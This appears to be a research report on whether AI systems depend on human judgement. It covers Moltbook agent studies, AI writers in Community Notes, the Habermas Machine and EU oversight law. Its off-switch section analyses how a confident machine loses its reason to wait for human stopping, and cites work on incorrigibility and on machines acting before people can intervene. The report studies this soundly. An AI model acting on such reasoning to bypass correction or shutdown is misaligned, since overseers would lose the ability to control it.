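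| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 | 1.8 million | 38,830 that posted |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1,044,201 | 3.2 million | 148,335 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 120,811 that posted |

Feng and colleagues looked for norms in the 189 submolts with at least a hundred posts. They used an algorithm to group posts with similar content, then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 groups as following one, and 130 of the submolts had at least one such group.

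Feng and colleagues also studied how agents reacted to a flood of spam. On 9 February, 96 percent of new posts followed a fixed format for trading tokens in a system called mbc-20. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of them complaints. Some complaints came from communities that the token posts had never reached. Feng and colleagues regard this as agents enforcing a shared norm.

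The evidence for recurring patterns is good, but a recurring pattern can arise without any social process. If a thousand agents run on similar models and follow the same instructions, they will write similar posts even if they never read each other's. The complaints about spam may not come from a social process either, because human forums are full of them and an agent trained on such text might complain on its first day.

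Li and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that sustained interaction brings about, beyond whatever drift would have happened anyway. One of their tests asks whether agents learn from votes. For each block of ten posts by an agent, they found the 30 percent with the best scores and the 30 percent with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the best and away from the worst. If *d* is the distance in meaning between two sets of posts, then:

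net progress = [*d*(next, worst) − *d*(current, worst)] − [*d*(next, best) − *d*(current, best)]

A positive result means the agent's writing moved in the direction the voters rewarded. Li and colleagues then shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and were almost indistinguishable from the shuffled ones.

In another test, Li and colleagues compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on somebody's post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in content to that post than the earlier ones. The result was about the same when they used a random post from that day in place of the one the agent had commented on.

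Feng and colleagues, by contrast, report that agents respond strongly to upvotes. They compared the posts of 9,214 agents before and after each agent's most upvoted post. For 71 percent of the agents, the later posts were less similar to the agent's description of itself. But they had no shuffled comparison, and their data show that agents drift away from their descriptions during the first week anyway. The token posts, which make up 57 percent of their dataset, could also have pulled the later posts away from the descriptions. Li and colleagues' test is more convincing on whether votes change what agents write about, but it doesn't test whether votes make agents write more, which Feng and colleagues also report for popular agents.

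Li and colleagues' method is also limited because it measures the average content of ten or twenty posts, which would barely change if an agent picked up one new word. If every agent on Moltbook had adopted the same nickname for its owner, these tests could easily have missed it. The results are evidence against agents reshaping each other's interests, but they provide little evidence about small conventions like those in the naming game.

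To test for one kind of shared knowledge, researchers published 45 posts on Moltbook asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which didn't match each other. This is weak evidence that the agents lacked such knowledge, because they ignored a great many posts on Moltbook, whatever the subject.

The agents had little conversation through which they could influence one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91 percent of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 86 percent of threads no comment received a reply. When one agent responded to another, the other responded back only 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Many communities also had no common subject. Posts in the chess community, for example, were about subjects other than chess. This is compatible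 with the norms that Feng and colleagues found, since a community can have several recurring styles of post without having a common subject.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also used software to classify how comments related to the posts they answered. It classified 65 percent as having no argumentative connection and only 0.01 percent as disagreement. The second figure is probably too low, because Feng and colleagues, using a different classifier, found open hostility in 3.6 percent of comments on non-hostile posts. Still, Moltbook offered very little of the structured disagreement that Jelinek and colleagues say shared reference rests on.

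### Who was steering the agents?

Each Moltbook agent has a human owner, who installs it and confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The agent also follows instructions from the site's operators. In early February, the operators began instructing agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. At each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it.

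Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the instruction files and compared the agents' behaviour before and after six changes. On 8 February the operators limited what new agents could do on their first day, and average first-day activity fell by 88 percent. On 14 February they told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, and such posts there fell by 83 percent. Softer advice, such as a request to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

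Some of these effects are less impressive than they look. A cap on activity would reduce activity among people as well as agents. Total posting also fell around the time of the cryptocurrency rule, so the share of cryptocurrency posts in the main community dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. It rose to 53 percent after a later rule change. The operators could switch some behaviour on and off, but they didn't control everything.

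The owners' influence is harder to measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no overlap in vocabulary between owners' profiles on X and their agents' profiles, and infer that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity. However, an owner can tell an agent to advertise a token even if their profiles have no words in common. According to Feng and colleagues, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) by Ning Li used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes.

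Some accounts may not have used a language model for most of their posts. The busiest persistent account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which suggests a script. The token flood may also have come from scripts, since its posts followed a format that a simple program could fill in and whoever posted them hoped to gain something. People often did not leave the agents on Moltbook alone, so it is poor evidence of what agents do without human involvement.

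### Does coordination shut people out?

The naming game and Moltbook produced different results partly because their agents had different reasons to adapt. In the naming game, agents met repeatedly, remembered recent rounds and earned points for matching. On Moltbook, most agents never had a second exchange with the same partner and gained nothing by agreeing. Researchers also disagree about how much Moltbook's agents could remember. Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of the agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say nothing persisted between sessions.

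The council's three agents would be closer to the naming game than to Moltbook, because they would deal with each other every day, keep records and probably have instructions to be consistent. They could well settle on a lasting label by themselves instead of talking past each other like the agents on Moltbook. This would be a small case of what Jelinek and colleagues call Synthetic Sociality.

But neither body of research shows agents excluding people from meaning. Under Quadrangulation's failure condition, exclusion would mean that people could no longer revise what the agents had agreed on. In the naming game, nobody wanted to object to the winning letter. On Moltbook, a few people could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing a text file, so those few had considerable control, though the site's readers had none.

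A council could test for this before relying on the agents. It could let them agree on a label for a set of old letters, then raise the same well-founded objection after one week in some trials and after six months of use in others. If the late objection changed nothing, the agents' coordination would have become a barrier to the residents, whether or not the label meant anything to the machines.

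In Ashery and colleagues' committed-minority experiments, a few persistent agents could move a population to a new name. A few persistent residents might keep their influence in the same way, provided that the agents treat them as partners in the exchange. However, the persistent agents were software and could repeat themselves in every round, which would be harder for residents because they get tired and have to go to work.

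## How can a system be built so that it needs human judgement?

A system needs human judgement if it can't produce a valid result without that judgement. Jelinek and colleagues offer no design for such a system, but others have built or analysed several for their own purposes. On the social network X, the Community Notes feature shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, drafts joint statements from what the members of a group write, and the members choose among them. The off-switch game is a mathematical model of when a machine does better by letting a person stop it.

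All three are older than the term Quadrangulation, and their makers did not present them as examples of it. They can be compared by asking whether people can still overturn the result and whether the system stalls if nobody takes part.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate those notes. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. Under a simple vote count, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked.

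The software doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, using a model that Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) set out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is the average level of all ratings, and the rater intercept is higher for generous raters than for harsh ones. Each rater and each note also has a factor, which is its position on a shared scale that in practice mostly tracks left and right. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's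 score.

Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, recalculated the scores using X's published code and data. A note needs a score above 0.4 to be rated "helpful", and they found no note with that status below the threshold. X runs several versions of the model. The core version and three variants account for 89.4 percent of published notes.

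Suppose a politician posts that crime in a city has doubled, and someone proposes the note "This politician has been lying about crime for years". Ten people rate it. Their past ratings give five of them a factor of +1 and the other five a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall mean be 0.4 and every rater intercept be 0. The first five rate the note helpful and the other five rate it not helpful. The model then needs a note intercept *b* and a note factor *f* that fit both groups:

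0.4 + *b* + *f* = 1

0.4 + *b* − *f* = 0

The solution is *b* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.5. The model attributes most of the enthusiasm to viewpoint, so the note fails. If a hundred more people from the first group rate the note helpful, the share of raters who like it rises to 95 percent, but the equations and the score stay the same.

Another note cites the police figures, which show a 4 percent rise. In each group, four people rate it helpful and one rates it somewhat helpful, so both groups average 0.9. For this note, *b* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, and the note passes.

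Real scores are lower because the model pulls every note intercept towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings. In Goyal and colleagues' simplified formula, the model adds up what is left of each rating and divides the sum by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 2, the police note would score 5/12, or about 0.42, from its ten ratings. With five ratings and the same average, it would score 2.5/7, or about 0.36, and stay hidden.

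Like Jelinek and colleagues' theory, this rule uses disagreement. Agreement between two raters is informative because they have a record of disagreeing. But no note appears where the camps stay divided. If complainants and the teenagers' parents split over the label "antisocial behaviour", the label would never appear. That seems right for a disputed description, but less so when the note would correct a false claim about crime that one camp wants to believe.

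### What changed when AI began writing notes?

X announced on 1 July 2025 that software could also propose Community Notes (The Week, 2025). *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) explains the reasoning. People and language models would both write notes, but only people would decide which ones appeared, and their ratings would help train the models.

The first AI writer started in September 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the period to March 2026, counted 24 active AI accounts. They wrote 7.4 percent of all notes and 13.9 percent of those that X displayed. AI notes reached helpful status 18.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for human notes.

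The share of notes written by AI then grew quickly. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the feature, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one program, their own Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed from 2 to 29 June 2026. Its notes received only 22 percent of the ratings. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers, human and AI, rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

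*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested whether AI notes are better or just go to easier posts. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, with an advantage of about ten percentage points among centrists. But 13 percent of the AI notes reached helpful status, against 18 percent of the human ones. The AI writer could only start once enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18, and the difference in how many notes reached helpful status was then not statistically significant.

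People still object to many AI notes, often for a reason that fact-checking can't fix. R Street found that about half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the reason "note not needed". Some rejected notes were accurate but answered a joke as though it were a factual claim. Recognising the joke requires understanding how the post was meant in the conversation, and raters did this better than the software.

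### Do the raters still decide?

No AI note can appear on X without human ratings. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at about ten ratings. Ratings also determine how many notes an AI account may submit. X calculates a "hit rate", which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total. An account with a hit rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may submit 500.

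However, software determines most of what raters see from an AI writer. The largest feed available to the Community Writer in June contained 682,889 posts that at least one user had flagged for a possible problem. A model predicted which posts could get a helpful note and passed 17 percent of them. Other models drafted notes for 76,787 posts, then rejected most of the drafts. Raters received AI notes on 8,981 posts from this feed, and 946 of those posts ended up with a helpful AI note. Human contributors could still write notes on any of the discarded posts, but they had to find them without the AI's help.

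The Community Writer also checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it can also end a discussion before more people have joined it.

Miller and colleagues found that 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes, and infer that human contributors saw no need to write an alternative, which may be true of some posts. But the Community Writer wrote first on 60 percent of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, and a contributor who finds a decent note may not bother to think of a different one. Ratings can't measure this loss because people can only rate notes that have been written.

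Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, has argued that power over notes is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers who run bots. The largest writer, the Community Writer, now belongs to X's own team, so the worry applies at least as much to the company. Outsiders can check much of how the Community Writer works, because it uses only the public interface, follows the same rules as its competitors and has published code. But they can't easily check whether one dominant writer's choice of subjects gradually changes what people expect a note to be about.

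The more pressing problem is a shortage of raters. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted about 605,000 people active in a month, nearly all of them as raters, since only about 40,000 wrote notes. Yet among notes written since January 2024, only 9.4 percent had helpful status, and 87.1 percent were still classed as needing more ratings. Some of these had plenty of ratings but lacked support from both sides, while others were still waiting for ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings.

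The system stalls without people, but the post that prompted the note stays up, so a stalled correction helps someone spreading a false claim as much as a rejected one would.

Letting people do more than rate has made the shortage worse. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which the language model Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Later versions scored higher than first drafts, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those associated with the largest gains. But only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of AI-written and 9.0 percent of human-written notes. The median collaborative note had five raters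 across all its versions, and only 41 percent of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

The comparison may be unfair to the collaborative notes, because three quarters of those posts had attracted no other notes and may have been harder cases. More tellingly, Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticised sources but only 1.2 percent of those that made value judgements. Adopting so few value judgements may be sensible in a fact-check, but in a dispute over what the trouble in a car park is about, it would exclude much of what the residents had to contribute.

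Human control also lets people overturn good notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The person who made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and about a day later it had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but such a campaign could exploit a weakness in the scoring model. Goyal and colleagues point out that the model treats new raters as politically neutral until it has enough data on them, and a neutral rater's opinion counts fully towards the note's score.

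One proposal would give more weight to raters whose past ratings, after allowing for ideology, match the quality estimates that the model derives from everybody's ratings. In tests on 45 million ratings, the method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on notes with many ratings. It would help with both manipulation and the shortage of ratings. However, someone who often sees a problem before others do could look unreliable and lose influence.

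### The Habermas Machine

In Community Notes, people judge a text that someone else has finished. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which starts earlier, with the opinions of the people it is meant to help agree. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

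Suppose five neighbours are asked whether the council should lock the car park at night. Each writes a short opinion in private. A language model turns these into many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each neighbour would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a few. The neighbours then rank the selected statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the neighbours also rank.

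More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, mostly in groups of about five. In one comparison, a human mediator wrote a statement from the same opinions and critiques the machine received. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. But the mediators were study participants, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator.

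Participants' views also moved closer together after the process, which did not happen when people only exchanged views without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues' analysis of the texts found that the revised statements gave dissenting critiques considerable weight, which suggests that the machine did not simply favour the majority, as they had worried it might. A virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the make-up of the British population produced similar results.

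The main objection is that the participants never talk to each other. Each writes to a model and reads its account of the group's views. In the car park case, a resident who knew that the letters began before the youth club closed could give the dates in a critique, but the critique would go to the model. A neighbour who blamed the closure might see only a smoother sentence about "several causes", without learning that someone had found a mistake in the argument.

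*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas sees some consensus as something people need before they can argue with each other, rather than as the goal of deliberation. The paper also cites critics who say that such tools encourage people to treat political conflict as a technical problem.

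One reply is that the system doesn't have to hide conflict. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a statement could also set out where a group agrees and where it still disagrees, and then serve as the agenda for a later discussion or vote. This answers the complaint about consensus better than the complaint about exchange, because the neighbours would have an accurate list of their disagreements but would still have to meet to discuss them.

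According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the Habermas Machine also doesn't inform participants and is meant for people who already know the subject. If all five neighbours wrongly believe that the youth club closed in February, a statement they all endorse will probably repeat the mistake.

The system Tessler and colleagues ran would stall without people, because there would be no opinions to summarise and no rankings to count. But it already contains a model that predicts how each person would rank a statement, so an organiser could skip the real ranking and use the predictions instead. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that existing systems speed up the mediator's work but still require participants to read, write and come back. That burden is real, as the shortage of raters on X shows, but removing it also removes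 what made the process depend on participants.

### The off-switch game

The rules of the process require a ranking step but the models don't, so an organiser can drop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a machine could have its own reason to wait for people.

A machine could take an action but doesn't have enough information to determine whether that would benefit the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Its only goal is to do what is good for the person, who knows more about what that is.

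Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. A person with perfect judgement would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the person errs 20 percent of the time in both directions, they allow only 80 percent of good actions and let through 20 percent of bad ones. Waiting is then worth

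0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

That is still better than acting. At an error rate of 40 percent, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once.

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *p* be the probability the machine assigns to the action being good, and *e* the person's error rate. Waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10, so waiting gains 10(1 − *p* − *e*) over acting. Waiting is better only if *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, which means the person's error rate must be lower than the probability the machine assigns to the action being bad.

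| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

As the machine grows more certain, it gains less from waiting for a person's judgement, even if that person is always right. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the machine soon does better by acting without waiting. If the council's agent had sorted letters for two years and was 95 percent sure of its label, it would have no reason to wait for residents who were right 90 percent of the time.

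If the machine's 95 percent confidence is accurate, this may be acceptable when the only aim is to get good results. The danger is that the confidence is unjustified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a machine can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its programmers misdescribe what people might want. If the true answer isn't among the possibilities the machine considers, more evidence may make it more confident in a wrong one. For example, an agent that can choose only between "antisocial behaviour", "noise" and "litter" can't recognise that the letters may really be about a youth club.

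Later papers have found other ways for the result to fail. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. The best strategy for the pair can then be for the machine to sometimes act without giving the person a chance to stop it, even if the person is perfectly rational. In some cases, allowing a limited exchange of messages made the machine defer less. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumptions that the machine values learning and that it can be sure to learn the person's actual preferences by waiting.

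The game also gives no value to people having a say, since they matter only as a source of information. A designer could add a bonus for waiting, so that the machine would defer even when it was certain. But then the machine would defer because of the bonus, and the size of the bonus would depend on how much the designer cared about people's right to decide.

### Training models to ask

The off-switch game describes what an ideally rational machine would do, but doesn't explain how to train a real one. The closest practical work trains language models to ask questions when a request is unclear.

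Language models have tended to guess instead, partly because of how developers collect feedback. An annotator compares two replies to the same request, and a complete answer usually looks better than a question, even when the request is ambiguous. For example, a user who asks "When did the club close?" could mean the youth club or the nightclub next door. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) simulated how users with different meanings in mind would answer a clarifying question, let the model respond, and judged the question by whether each user got the right answer. Models trained on these judgements improved by about 5 percent on a standard measure of answer quality.

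*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to longer tasks. It simulates several further turns of a conversation and rewards a reply for its effect on the final result. In a study with 201 people who worked on documents with a model, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. So asking a question can save people time overall if it prevents a wrong draft.

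Teaching a model when to ask is harder. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed important details from programming tasks and let agents question a simulated user. Agents did much better when they asked for the missing details, but they struggled to tell which tasks had details missing. An agent that doesn't notice a missing detail will guess, and the user may never learn that there was a choice.

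These methods teach a model to ask questions but don't make it need the answers, because it can usually carry on with its best guess if the user says nothing. In all three studies, a language model also played the user for training or testing. This makes it easy to run thousands of conversations, but the models learned to depend on a reply whether or not it came from a person. A council that wanted its agents to depend on residents would have to control who was allowed to answer.

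### Which designs keep people in control?

| Design | Can people overturn the result? | Does it stall without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Yes, ratings can remove a note after it appears | Yes, but the disputed post stays up |
| Habermas Machine | Yes, during the process, by ranking and critique | Yes, unless an organiser replaces people with predictions |
| Machine in the off-switch game | Only while it has a reason to wait | Only while it is uncertain enough |
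| Model trained to ask | They can correct its answer | Usually not |

Community Notes does best on both questions because the AI writers can't change the rule that keeps their notes hidden until people have rated them. The rule applies however good the Community Writer becomes at predicting ratings. In the off-switch game, the machine depends on human judgement because it is uncertain, so the dependence fades as it learns.

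This is awkward for Jelinek and colleagues, who want agents to learn to depend on human judgement instead of having that dependence imposed from outside. The strongest of these designs relies on an external check. Unlike an ordinary approval step, it doesn't let one official give approval alone, and people can withdraw the approval later. But the raters still become involved only after the AI has drafted its interpretation. The Habermas Machine comes closer to making people part of the interpretation, since it has nothing to interpret until they have written something.

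The council could combine the two. Residents would first write what they think the problem is, the agents would draft descriptions from those accounts, and a description would become official only if people who usually disagree about the neighbourhood supported it. Later ratings could remove it. But the scoring model would work poorly here, because it needs a long history of ratings to work out who usually disagrees, and a neighbourhood with one car park dispute doesn't have one. The council would have to decide which groups must agree, and whether the teenagers are one of them.

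## What do laws and public bodies require, and which people must take part?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. These overseers are usually employees of the organisation that uses the system. People whose benefit claims or job applications go through such a system have a right to know it is being used, and sometimes to get an explanation. For some fully automated decisions, European data protection law also lets the person concerned demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the outcome. But neither law would oblige the council in the car park case to ask the residents or the teenagers what the letters were about.

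### What must an overseer be able to do?

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the oversight duty as amended in July 2026. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. If a benefits agency buys software to assess claims, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

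The system has to give the people who oversee it certain abilities. For a caseworker, they might look like this:

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that the software handles irregular earnings badly, and she can see when refusals double in a week |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that she tends to believe a fraud flag because a computer produced it |
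| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a risk score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance that the claimant lied |
| Disregard the output, or not use the system | She sets the score aside and works through the file |
| Override or reverse the output | She pays a claim that the software refused |
| Intervene or stop the system | She can halt it safely, without cutting off existing payments |

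The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't require the caseworker to use them. If she can reverse refusals but never does, it is hard to say which item on the list the provider has breached, though Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because a caseworker can take a course on the bias and still confirm a wrong fraud flag.

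None of these abilities puts her in the loop as Baum and Laux define it. Software that pays and refuses claims by itself could in principle comply if she can watch it, reverse its decisions and stop it. That may not be enough in every case, because the measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk.

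An override button is useless if a manager forbids staff to press it. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by staff of the EU's data protection supervisor, describes such a case in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Article 26 directly addresses staff's authority to override decisions. It does less about workloads, because it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

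All of this applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. A company can't take a system out of this category by adding human involvement. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is classified by its purpose, which human involvement doesn't change.

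The benefits software would be high-risk, because Annex III covers eligibility for essential public benefits. The council's letter-sorting agents probably wouldn't be, because Annex III doesn't list grouping complaints about a car park, although using the agents to assess individual teenagers could change that. An AI system can therefore influence how a neighbourhood understands a dispute without triggering any duty under Article 14.

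### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer adds more when the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1 percent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays at 10 percent. Real pairs will usually fall in between, because a stranger who closely resembles the wanted person may fool both reviewers.

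The recital that explains the rule (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm) allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. That makes the rule cheaper to follow, but colleagues may be reluctant to contradict each other. The European Union's TechDispatch describes two versions of this double check. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, each person decides without knowing the other's decision, so the first judgement can't influence the second.

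The two-person requirement has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so a legislature that uses the exception removes the check where mistakes can be most serious.

### When do the rules apply?

No deployer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect more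 time if the standards are late again.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that installed its software in 2027 might therefore have almost three more years to comply.

The amendments also weakened the general duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training. The European Union's regulation lets the Commission limit specific requirements for regulated products, including those on oversight, where product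 law already gives equal or better protection.

Detailed guidance on how to comply is still missing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk, and state that separate guidelines will cover compliance. The Commission had adopted neither set by 20 November 2026. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a practical guide to Article 14.

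A European standard on oversight is also in draft. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. It covers overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent. If the final version requires an actual test for automation bias, providers that follow it will have to do more than tell overseers about the bias. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

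### When is a score already a decision?

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When organisations rely on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

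The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could have software score every applicant and a clerk sign every refusal, then argue that a human made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A bank in Germany had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but got only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

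The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the bank often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't refused the loan. So a court has to look at what determined the outcome, even if a person at the bank signed the decision.

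The ruling doesn't specify how strongly is strongly enough, and counting how often people agree with a system won't answer that. The European Union's TechDispatch cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. (A separate EU law covers police data, but the problem is the same.) That figure could come from officers who never thought for themselves or from careful officers using an accurate tool. Looking at what officers did when the file contradicted the score would be more informative.

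In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It is hard to contest a score without knowing what went into it.

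In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The July 2026 regulation on the AI Act didn't make that change. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes a test like the Court's. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result.

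### Review that loosens in Utah

In the United States, California's privacy regulations set out what a person must do to count as involved in an automated decision. The person must know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Under a separate California law, in force since 2025, only a physician or another qualified professional can decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary, so an insurer can't let software alone refuse it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed the Act before it took effect.

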